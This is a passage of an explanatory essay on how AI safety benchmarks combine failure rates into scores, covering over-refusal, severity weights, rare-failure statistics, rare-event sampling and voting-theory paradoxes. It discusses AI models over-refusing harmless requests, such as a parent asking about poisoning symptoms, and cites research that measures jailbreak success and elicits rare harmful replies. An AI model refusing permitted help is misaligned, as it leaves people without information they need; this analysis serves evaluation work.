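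The models refused only five times across 1,020 harmless requests set in high-risk workplaces, so an ordinary over-refusal test would have shown almost no difference between them.

The Safe Agency Score may penalize models for correctly leaving files alone. Dividing each published score by B − U gives an S of at least 96% for every model that scored above zero. Haiku therefore completed nearly all the harmless tasks correctly, even though it changed a file on only 65% of the requests. Either the grading was lenient, or many of those requests, such as requests for a summary, needed no change and Haiku lost points for not making one.

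AutomationBench-AA, another Artificial Analysis test of office agents, instead gives zero to an agent that does nothing. Each task has objectives to complete and guardrails the agent must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task, and otherwise its score is the percentage of objectives it completed. Giving inaction zero stops inactive agents from ranking well, but it recreates the problem with accuracy on SimpleQA, because an agent that would otherwise score zero can't lower its score by risking a broken guardrail.

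### Does over-refusal belong in a safety score?

One view is that over-refusal makes a model less useful and should stay out of its safety score. Scale AI describes a low over-refusal score as a sign of better utility and ranks models by risk alone. Someone who is refused a historical account of a crime can look it up elsewhere, but the victims of an attack cannot undo it. Combining the two scores also lets a developer offset dangerous answers with helpful ones. When the two scores are weighted equally, Claude Opus 4 ranks ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though its risk score is more than twice as high. That ranking would mislead a buyer who wanted protection against misuse.

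The opposing view is that refusals can cause harm. A parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product may ask which symptoms are dangerous, and a model that reacts to the mention of poison may refuse to answer. That refusal is a safety failure in the ordinary sense of "safety". An "I don't know" can do similar damage if the model does know and the user has nobody else to ask. Leaving these cases out of the failure count also rewards a model that does nothing, as the Codex result shows.

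The Codex result shows that evaluators need to test harmless requests, but they don't have to add the results to the risk score. They could set a limit on refusals instead. If FORTRESS ranked only models that refused fewer than 10% of benign prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku would drop out and o3 would come first. The other 24 models would keep their order by risk, and helpfulness could not offset a dangerous answer. The choice of limit would also be open to dispute, since a limit of 25% would exclude no models.

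The case of the poisoned child is a better argument for including some refusals in the safety score. An evaluator could count a refusal as a safety failure when the user needs the information to prevent an injury, and as a loss of usefulness otherwise. The over-refusal score in FORTRESS cannot make this distinction because it counts every refused benign prompt the same, regardless of how much the refusal harms the user.

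## How should rare but severe failures count?

A plain failure rate counts every failed prompt equally, so revealing a stranger's phone number counts as much as giving usable instructions for a nerve agent. Safety engineers instead describe risk as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its severity, or how much harm it does. An evaluator can include severity in an aggregate score by using severity weights, which set how much a failure in one category counts relative to a failure in another.

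In the running example, suppose that a weapons failure counts s times as much as any other failure. With 100 prompts in each category, the weighted totals are:

- model A: 4 + 6 + 20 + 2s = 30 + 2s
- model B: 8 + 9 + 5 + 4s = 22 + 4s

The totals are equal when the weight s is 4. B ranks as safer when s is lower, and A when it is higher. Many people would say that helping someone build a weapon is far more than four times as bad as leaking an address, so they would pick A.

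### Choosing the severity weights

Few safety benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 36 do, while 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on the proportion of pass-or-fail outcomes. Of the 36, 14 justify their severity scale, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on the developers' judgement, take their labels from a language model or give no reason.

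Even a justified scale can leave unclear how far apart its levels are. If a benchmark grades harm from 1 to 5, a reader can't tell whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2 or a hundred times as bad. Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they built a small trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They took four levels from a clinical assessment tool, numbered 0 to 3, and used expert judgement to convert them to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A failure at the top level therefore counts ten times as much as one at level 1, whereas with equal spacing it would count three times as much.

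That difference is enough to reverse the order of models A and B. If two evaluators agree to put weapons failures at the top level and all others at level 1, they can still disagree about which model is safer. With equal spacing, s is 3 and B ranks as safer, scoring 34 to A's 36. The converted scale raises s to 10, which gives A a score of 50 and B a score of 62, so A ranks as safer.

A single weight per category is also crude, because failures in the same category can differ in severity. For example, a clumsy phishing email and a complete plan for emptying pension accounts both count as fraud. An evaluator can instead grade the severity of each response, but then the ranking depends on those grades as well as on the scale.

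### What six weapons failures can show

The case for A depends on very few failures. A failed 2 of its 100 weapons prompts and B failed 4. If both models were equally likely to fail, six failures would still split at least this unevenly about two-thirds of the time.

A higher severity weight doesn't make the comparison more reliable, because it multiplies the chance variation along with the difference. At s = 10, A's weighted total is 12 lower than B's, but the standard error of that difference is about 25, and 93% of the variance comes from the weapons category. One more weapons failure by A would raise the break-even weight from 4 to 8, and two more would put B ahead at any weight.

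A model with no failures at all needs separate treatment, because the usual formula would give its failure rate a standard error of zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

According to the rule of three, a model with no failures in n trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Having no failures on 100 weapons prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 3%, which is higher than A's observed rate. Having no failures on 1,000 prompts, the number per category in AILuminate, lowers the limit to 0.3%.

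Rare failures are especially hard to rule out in benchmarks with many narrow categories. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench, tests each model on 2,680 prompts, with only eight in each of its finest categories. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few prompts, but the exact calculation shows that a model with a perfect score on all eight could still have a failure rate of 31%. Even that figure assumes the eight prompts are independent, but they are a base prompt and a variant in each of four languages.

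Comparing two models takes more data than putting a limit on one. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The table applies this to pairs of models in which one fails twice as often as the other.

| True failure rates | Prompts needed per model |
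|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.02% and 0.04% | 118,000 |
| 1 and 2 in a million | 23.5 million |

In each row, the evaluator would expect roughly 23 failures from one model and 47 from the other. Precision depends mainly on the number of failures, so the evaluator needs more prompts when failures are rarer.

### How often people make each request

The likelihood of a harmful response has two parts: how often users make a certain kind of request, and how often the model fails when they do. A benchmark measures only the second. Yu and colleagues estimate the first from WildChat, a collection of about a million real messages to chatbots, and multiply the two:

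expected frequency = failure rate × share of real requests.

One paper takes its failure rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the prompts about sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism, so its failure rates in the two categories look similar. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real requests and violence 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate by the category's share of requests gives an expected 11.5 or so failures on sexual content and 1.2 on violence per 1,000 requests of all kinds. A shorter table in the paper swaps the two refusal rates, and its results don't follow from this formula. With that table's rates, the correct results would be about 9.0 and 1.5, so failures on sexual content are more frequent either way.

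Within a category, this weighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, so it can't change their order. Yu and colleagues say that it preserves model rankings. That is true of each category separately, but a total across categories can reverse, as their own figures for two models show:

| Category | Share of real requests | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
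| Hate | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| **Category average** | | **14.9%** | **17.1%** |
| **Expected failures per 1,000 requests** | | **20.0** | **13.7** |

Claude 3 Opus has the lower failure rate in three categories and on average, but Llama 3 8B has fewer expected failures in total. Sexual content accounts for 86% of the requests in these four categories, and self-harm for less than 1%, so the total depends almost entirely on sexual content. The total also counts an explicit story as heavily as advice on suicide. With severity weights, Claude 3 Opus regains the lead if a failure in any of the other three categories counts more than about 15 times as much as one on sexual content.

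The shares also depend on the product. WildChat's users may not resemble a bank's customers, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the data have sampling biases. A company could calculate the shares from its own logs instead. If the other three kinds of request are equally common, the order of models A and B changes when privacy requests exceed a sixth of the total.

Weighting by exposure can also mix up a model's behaviour with its popularity. In the teenage mental-health trial, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. But Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as large, mostly because they assume it has 59% of the users and Claude has 3%. Dividing their harm estimates by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.5 for Claude,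 so Claude ranks worse on that measure. A health agency deciding which company to contact first needs the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

Yu and colleagues also work through a case in which severity is measured in money. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages a day, and estimate what copyright violations would cost it in a year:

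| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Messages per year | 3.65 million |
| Share that are relevant jailbreaks | 1% |
| Model's failure rate on them | 0.6% |
| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Damages per lawsuit | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They present it as an illustration, and several of the factors are guesses. For example, the 1% covers all jailbreaks because they had no figure for copyright alone.

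The last factor, $31,591, is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. Awards within two standard deviations of it range from a few hundred dollars to nearly $3 million. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their ordinary mean is about 13 times larger, which raises the expected cost to about $180,000. About half of that would come from the largest 1% of awards. Using a typical loss as the severity therefore leaves out most of the expected harm when a few cases are far worse than the rest.

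### Deaths and hospital stays in drug trials

Medical researchers have long counted rare severe events in the same total as common milder ones. Many drug trials use a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as having had an event if any one of several things happens, such as death, a stroke or a hospital stay. *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management*, a review of heart failure trials, explains that the larger number of events makes the result more precise, so a trial can be smaller or shorter.

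*The win ratio in cardiology trials* gives figures for EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of the drug empagliflozin in about 6,000 people with heart failure. Its composite endpoint was hospitalisation for heart failure or death from cardiovascular disease, whichever came first:

| Event | Empagliflozin | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisation | 259 | 352 | −93 |
| Death without earlier hospitalisation | 156 | 159 | −3 |
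| **Composite** | **415** | **511** | **−96** |
| All cardiovascular deaths | 219 | 244 | −25 |

Hospitalisations account for 93 of the 96 fewer events in the composite. Because the analysis counted only each patient's first event, it left out 148 deaths that followed a hospital stay. Even with those included, the difference of 25 deaths has a standard error of about 21, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial gives strong evidence that the drug keeps people out of hospital, but a reader who saw only "hospitalisation or death" might think the evidence that it prevents deaths was just as strong.

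When a trial combines several events into one outcome, *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* points out, each event is weighted by how often it occurs, regardless of its importance to patients. The DREAM trial combined new cases of diabetes with deaths, and the benefit came mostly from fewer cases of diabetes, according to *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research*. *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials* describes a more extreme mixture in a trial of steroids for chronic lung disease, which counted death, needing a breathing tube, returning to hospital and needing more medication all as "treatment failure". After 30 days, treatment had failed for 33% of the placebo group and 23% of the steroid group, but those percentages don't show whether the steroids saved any lives.

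In 2005, Montori and colleagues proposed three conditions for trusting a composite outcome. The events it combines should matter about equally to patients, happen about equally often and respond similarly to the treatment. A composite for models A and B meets none of these conditions. A weapons failure is much worse than most privacy failures, the two models had 25 privacy failures between them but only six weapons failures, and A does better than B on weapons but worse on privacy.

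A safety test can also lose severe failures the way EMPEROR-Preserved lost deaths. If a tester ends each conversation at the model's first failure, the tester won't find out whether a serious failure would have followed a mild one.

### When good answers hide harmful ones

Averages and user preferences can hide severe failures even within a single category. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) used data from MOOVE, a platform where more than 736 clinicians compared medical answers from 13 language models. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, and Elhassan and colleagues counted −1 or −2 as a failure.

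| Model | Place by preference | Mean harmlessness rating | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1st | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2nd | 0.92 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3rd | 1.16 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | 10th | 0.93 | 14.8% |

GPT-OSS 120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed two and a half times as often as the more cautious Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B Meditron and Gemini had almost the same mean rating, but Llama failed twice as often. Llama's very good answers offset its harmful ones in the mean, but they would not help a patient who received a harmful answer.

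These figures don't establish which model is safer, and Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading them as a head-to-head comparison. Different models answered different questions, and difficulty varied widely between specialties. In endocrinology, 0.5% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 38.2% in pathology. Differences in the mix of specialties each model was asked about could therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini.

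Comparisons in which one clinician rated both answers avoid this problem. In about 5,200 of these, clinicians preferred the answer they had rated more harmful only 4.0% of the time. But in 46.0%, including that 4.0%, the preferred answer was rated no better on harmlessness than the rejected one. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. A preference ranking therefore works like an aggregate score with hidden weights, in which qualities present in every answer can outweigh an occasional dangerous mistake.

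### Failures too rare for a test set

Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test would probably never find one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. A failure that happens once in a million messages would occur over 2,500 times a day. Researchers have recently developed several ways to estimate such rates.

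The simplest way to find rare failures is to ask the same question many times, since a language model's replies vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only each model's most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen when there were few attempts, but the order reversed after about 1,000.

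Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid so many attempts. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each one. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge to recognise harm.

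*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains an altered model to produce the rare event more often, and estimates rates as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The paper tests it only on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, because measuring how much the estimates vary took many repeated runs for each of hundreds of events. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2's rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate on average. That is impressive for events this rare, but too imprecise to distinguish two models if one failed twice as often as the other.

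Any importance sampling estimate will usually be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original does produce. This becomes likely when an evaluator broadens an outcome category after collecting the data. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling only from the original model. Partway through each batch of replies, they copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. They divide each copied partial reply's probability among its copies, so one representing 1% of the total might become ten copies representing 0.1% each.

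They then tested the effect of changing the definition of harm. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces toxic text, then lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same samples. Two methods that sample from altered distributions, including the one from Angell and colleagues, were off by about 60% at the lowest threshold, while the best versions of the new method were off by 1% to 2%. For a rarer event, though, the new method's results varied so much from run to run that the standard deviation exceeded the estimate.

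The methods so far estimate the risk of a particular prompt, but users phrase the same request in many ways, and the wording greatly affects the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

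In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the riskiest prompt is to produce a harmful reply, among many more prompts than an evaluator can test. They measure this chance for each test prompt and look at how the highest chances grow with the number of prompts. If p is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

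Most of these misuse forecasts were for the chance that a model produces one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful reply. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. People who want to misuse a model will change their prompts until one works, so the forecasts could be far too low for the users who cause the most concern.

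### Weights, limits and separate results

An evaluator can handle severe categories with severity weights, with a hard limit on failures in each severe category, or by reporting those categories separately. For models A and B, the results are:

| Treatment of weapons failures | Result |
|---|---|
| Severity weight of 3 | B ranks as safer |
| Severity weight of 10 | A ranks as safer |
| Limit of 3% | A passes, B is excluded |
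| Limit of 5% | Both pass, and B has the lower average |
| Separate result | A had 2 weapons failures and B had 4; B averages 7.3% elsewhere and A 10.0% |

Severity weights always produce a complete ranking and give credit for every improvement. But they let a model make up for any severe failure by avoiding enough mild ones. If a weapons failure counts 10 times as much as a privacy leak, avoiding ten leaks makes up for one weapons failure. That kind of trade may be reasonable between fraud and privacy leaks, which can both be partly repaired, but many people would reject it for mass-casualty weapons.

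A hard limit rules out such trades and is familiar from safety engineering, where standards set a maximum probability of dangerous failure. Showing that a model meets the limit is difficult. A's 2 failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6%, so A passes a 3% limit only if the evaluator ignores sampling error. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A model whose true rate was half the limit would pass that test only 22% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few failures would be fairer to good models, but it costs more. A limit also does not rank the models that pass, and it gives developers no reason to improve once they are well below it.

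Reporting severe failures separately keeps them visible and shows how few there are. For medical models, Elhassan and colleagues recommend publishing failure rates on safety-critical criteria separately from preference scores. But separate reporting doesn't produce a ranking, so readers who want one may combine the numbers themselves or look only at the average.

With only 100 prompts per category, separate reporting is the best choice for A and B, because under a limit or severity weights the ranking would depend on a difference of two failures. If the evaluator ran several thousand weapons prompts, a limit would become practical for that category, and severity weights could still combine fraud, self-harm and privacy. The evaluator would need to set the limit and the weights before seeing the results, since any weapons limit from 2% up to just under 4% excludes B but not A.

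## Is there a fair way to combine categories into one score?

No rule that uses only the order of the models in each category can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Rules that use the failure rates themselves can, but only if someone decides how a failure in one category compares with a failure in another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the first result around 1950, while studying how groups make joint decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies it to AI benchmarks by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Outcome categories can replace tasks as the voters.

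### A majority cycle

Model A has a lower failure rate than model B in three of the four categories in the running example, so A wins a majority vote. With three models, a majority vote may produce no winner. Suppose the evaluator leaves out weapons and adds a third invented model, G:

| Category | Model A | Model B | Model G | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4% | 8% | 10% | A, B, G |
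| Self-harm | 6% | 9% | 5% | G, A, B |
| Privacy | 20% | 5% | 12% | B, G, A |

Model A beats B on fraud and self-harm, B beats G on fraud and privacy, and G beats A on self-harm and privacy. Every model beats one rival by two categories to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

The evaluator could compare two of the models and then match the winner against the third, but the result would depend on the order, because the model left until last always wins. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to G. If B and G go first, B wins and then loses to A. If G and A go first, G wins and then loses to B.

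Cycles also occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in Stanford's published scores for language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It compared the models on measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, instead of kinds of harm. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The paper reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, the search covered every trio of models and every trio from a list of six measures, so there were many chances to find one.

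### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other voting rule could do better. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he wrote down conditions that people might expect a fair rule to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five, restated here for benchmarks:

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of orders in the categories |
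| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is safer than another in every category ranks as safer overall |
| Non-dictatorship | No single category always determines the overall order, regardless of the others |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two models depends only on how each category orders those two |

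Arrow proved that no rule that uses only the order of the models in each category can meet all five conditions when there are three or more models. Majority voting violates social ordering because it can produce a cycle. Ranking the models by weapons alone never produces a cycle, but it violates non-dictatorship because one category decides the whole ranking. Other rules avoid both problems but violate independence.

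The theorem shows that no rule of this kind can guarantee a good ranking for every possible set of results, though an individual benchmark ranking may still be good. With only two models, majority voting meets all five conditions. If one model is safer than all the others in every category, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto ranks it first.

The philosopher Susan Hurley doubted that the theorem applies when criteria take the place of voters. Unlike a person, a criterion always ranks the same options the same way, so it seems unnecessary to demand a rule that handles every possible order. Hurley was writing about moral values, but her argument also works for an evaluator ranking a fixed set of models on results already collected. It is weaker for a benchmark that will be used for years, because its designers have to choose a rule before they know which models it will rank, and they can't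 predict how the categories will order those models.

### Using scores as well as orders

Evaluators usually know the models' failure rates as well as how the models rank in each category, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use failure rates. The mean failure rate meets all five conditions once they are restated for scores. It always gives a ranking, a model that is safer in every category always has the lower mean, and a model's mean doesn't depend on any other model's results.

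But a mean treats one percentage point as equally important in every category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen showed that numerical scores do not remove the impossibility unless they are comparable from one voter to another. For a benchmark, we would need to know how many percentage points of fraud failures matter as much as one point of privacy failures. Failure rates are all percentages, but they don't measure how much harm each failure does. Halving the weight on privacy was enough to put A ahead of B. If nobody can defend one weight over another, the failure rates alone don't determine which model is safer.

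*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) raises the same difficulty about benchmarks for optimisation algorithms. Most of these benchmarks aim for one complete ranking, even though the criteria may have different scales and the test problems may differ in difficulty.

The median failure rate requires less comparison than the mean, because an evaluator only has to decide whether 6% on self-harm is better or worse than 5% on privacy, not by how much. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method based on median grades, in which voters rate candidates on a scale such as "excellent" to "poor". It avoids Arrow's impossibility result as long as voters share a common understanding of the grades. In a safety benchmark, a common understanding would require the judge to be equally strict in every category. A 5% failure rate means different things in privacy and weapons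 if the judge counts a general explanation as a failure only in privacy.

### Five rules applied to A and B

Two more rules are common in benchmarks. A model's mean win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all categories, that it wins. The Borda count, named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a model one point for each rival it beats in each category. Here are the results for A and B on all four categories:

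| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ranks as safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 8.0% | 6.5% | B |
| Median failure rate | 5.0% | 6.5% | A |
| Mean win rate | 75% | 25% | A |
| Borda count | 3 points | 1 point | A |
| Pairwise majority | 3 categories | 1 category | A |

A wins under four of the five rules, but these are not four separate reasons to prefer it, because with two models the last three rules all count the same three category wins. Gordienko and colleagues note that the Borda count and the mean win rate produce the same ranking with any number of models, because the win rate is the Borda count divided by the number of comparisons.

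The rules give different results because A's 20% failure rate on privacy affects them differently. The mean includes the full 20%, but A's median would stay at 5% even if its privacy rate rose to 100%. Rules based only on rankings leave out the size of every gap, so B's 15-point lead on privacy counts no more than A's 2-point lead on weapons.

The median meets Arrow's conditions, but it is a poor choice for a benchmark whose users worry about one very weak category, because it ignores extreme values. That makes sense when an extreme value is probably a mistake, such as one eccentric mark from a panel of examiners, but in a safety test the extreme value may be the most important result.

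### Adding a model and adding a category

Under the mean win rate, adding a model can change the order of the others, which gives developers a way to rig a leaderboard. Suppose three weak models are added to a comparison of A and B, and each of the three fails on 10% of the fraud, self-harm and privacy prompts and 5% of the weapons prompts. B beats all three in every category, and A beats them in every category except privacy. A now wins 12 of its 16 comparisons (75%) and B wins 13 (81%), so B moves into first place although neither model's results have changed.

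Adding a single model to a comparison can break a tie between two others. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, two models have ten wins each across nine tasks, but after another model is added, they have 16 and 19.

Gordienko and colleagues found similar changes in the MMLU data. They took the 15 most accurate models on a world history test and ranked them by their average place on accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as the Borda count. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, and Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 each moved up a place. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down the speed ranking but not GPT-3.5. Two versions of GPT-4 stayed in the top two places. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model changed the order of at least one pair among the original 15.

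The mean, the median and pairwise majority avoid this problem because they compare two models using only those models' results. But an evaluator who rescales the scores can bring it back. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, built a composite safety score for 12 models from four measures:

- the success rate of jailbreaks
- the share of confused replies, which neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply
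- the rise in the success rate from plain harmful requests to jailbreaks
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

On each measure, Pal gave 100 to the best of the 12 models and 0 to the worst, and placed the rest in between. The composite is the geometric mean of the four scores, which is the fourth root of their product. A model that comes last on any measure therefore gets 0 overall, even if it is only slightly behind the others. If an evaluator scored A and B this way on the four categories of the running example, both would get 0, because each does worse than the other in at least one category.

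An ordinary mean of rescaled scores also depends on which models are in the pool. With only A and B, A averaged 25 and B averaged 75 (lower is safer). Suppose a third model joins the pool and fails on 50% of prompts in every category except privacy, where it fails on 10%. Its high failure rates stretch the scales for fraud, self-harm and weapons, so the gaps between B and A in those categories become tiny. B's average falls to 5 while A's stays at 25, and B now ranks as safer.

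Pal's composite also counts nearly the same information twice. The jailbreak success rate and its increase over the rate for plain requests have a correlation of 0.996, and together they make up half of the weight. Pal points out this overlap and offers the composite only as a description for readers who want one number.

Adding a category can change the order of the models under each of the five rules. When the scores are averaged, adding privacy to the other three categories reverses the order. Under the other four rules, B leads on privacy alone, but A leads once fraud and self-harm are added.

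A third model's results contain no information about whether model A is safer than model B, so a scoring rule is flawed if adding that model reverses their order. Results in a new outcome category do contain such information, and a rule that never let them change the order would ignore relevant evidence. An evaluator can prevent added models from reversing the order by choosing another rule, but has to justify the choice of categories under any rule.

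### When two sets of categories agree

Suppose two evaluators use different categories and both find model H safer than model J. If they merge their categories, one would expect H to remain ahead. The mathematician and economist Peyton Young studied this requirement, called consistency, in the 1970s. The original version requires that if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, those are the winners when the groups vote together. Young used the condition to single out the rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, which include the Borda count.

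The mean failure rate is consistent. If one set has n₁ categories and a mean of m₁, and the other has n₂ categories and a mean of m₂, then

combined mean = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

If one model has a lower mean than another in each of two sets of categories, it also has the lower combined mean. The mean win rate is consistent in the same way, as long as the same models are compared throughout. Pairwise majority is also consistent for any two models, because a model that wins more categories than the other in each set wins more overall.

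The median is not consistent, as these invented failure rates show:

| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in one set of three categories | 1%, 2%, 8% | 1%, 3%, 3% |
| Median | 2% | 3% |
| Rates in another set of three | 8%, 8%, 9% | 3%, 9%, 9% |
| Median | 8% | 9% |
| **Median of all six** | **8%** | **3%** |

Both evaluators would rank H as safer, but J ranks as safer by a wide margin when they merge their data.

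Consistency doesn't guarantee any order when the two sets of categories disagree, so it can't determine whether A or B ranks higher, because A leads on three categories and B leads on privacy. It also requires each category to keep the same weight relative to the others in its set after the sets are combined.

The guarantee also fails if the sets overlap. Suppose a model leads its rival by 3 points on privacy and trails by 2 points on both fraud and self-harm. It leads when privacy is combined with either fraud or self-harm, but trails when all three categories are counted once. Two benchmarks that share a category can produce the same ranking even though combining their categories reverses it. Many safety benchmarks cover the same harms, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

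### Varied benchmarks have less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt examined 18 benchmarks, most of which test ability rather than safety. They measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of the models varies across its tasks, from 0 (identical orders) to 1 (orders as varied as random ones). They also measured its sensitivity, meaning how much a supposedly irrelevant change could alter the final ranking.

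Seven of the benchmarks rank models by mean score. For these, Zhang and Hardt's irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order. They used an algorithm to search for the share of answers to replace in each task that would disturb the overall ranking most. The other 11 benchmarks use win rates. For these, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then searched for the lower-ranked models whose addition would disturb that ranking most.

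More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity, measured by the share of pairs that changed order, was 0.96 for benchmarks that use means and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The search reversed 12% of pairs in SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common-sense questions and has a diversity of 0.82.

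This is partly arithmetic, because weights can change a ranking only if the tasks disagree. For benchmarks that use means, adding noise to a task has the same effect on the ranking as reducing its weight, so the algorithm was in effect searching for the most disruptive weights. It could cut one task's weight to 1% of another's or less, which an evaluator who had chosen the weights carefully would hardly call irrelevant. But even when no task could count more than twice as much as another, the search reversed 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

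An evaluator who scores models on many kinds of harm faces the same trade-off. Dropping the categories whose rankings conflict could make the overall ranking more stable, but it would hide the differences that matter most to some buyers.

### When majority voting works

Some patterns of results make majority cycles impossible. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns under which majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

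A pattern is single-peaked if the evaluator can arrange the models in a line so that every category has one best model and results worsen in both directions from it. Suppose the line runs from the most permissive model to the most cautious. The most cautious model would do best on harmful requests, and the most permissive would do best on over-refusal. A model in the middle might do best on medical questions by giving useful answers with suitable warnings. That model beats every more cautious one on over-refusal and medical questions, and every more permissive one on harmful requests and medical questions, so it wins overall.

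In a group-separable pattern, the evaluator can split any set of three or more models into two groups so that each category ranks every model in one group above every model in the other, though categories may differ on which group ranks higher. This pattern and the single-peaked one rule out cycles only if the number of categories is odd. In the remaining pattern, any two categories disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

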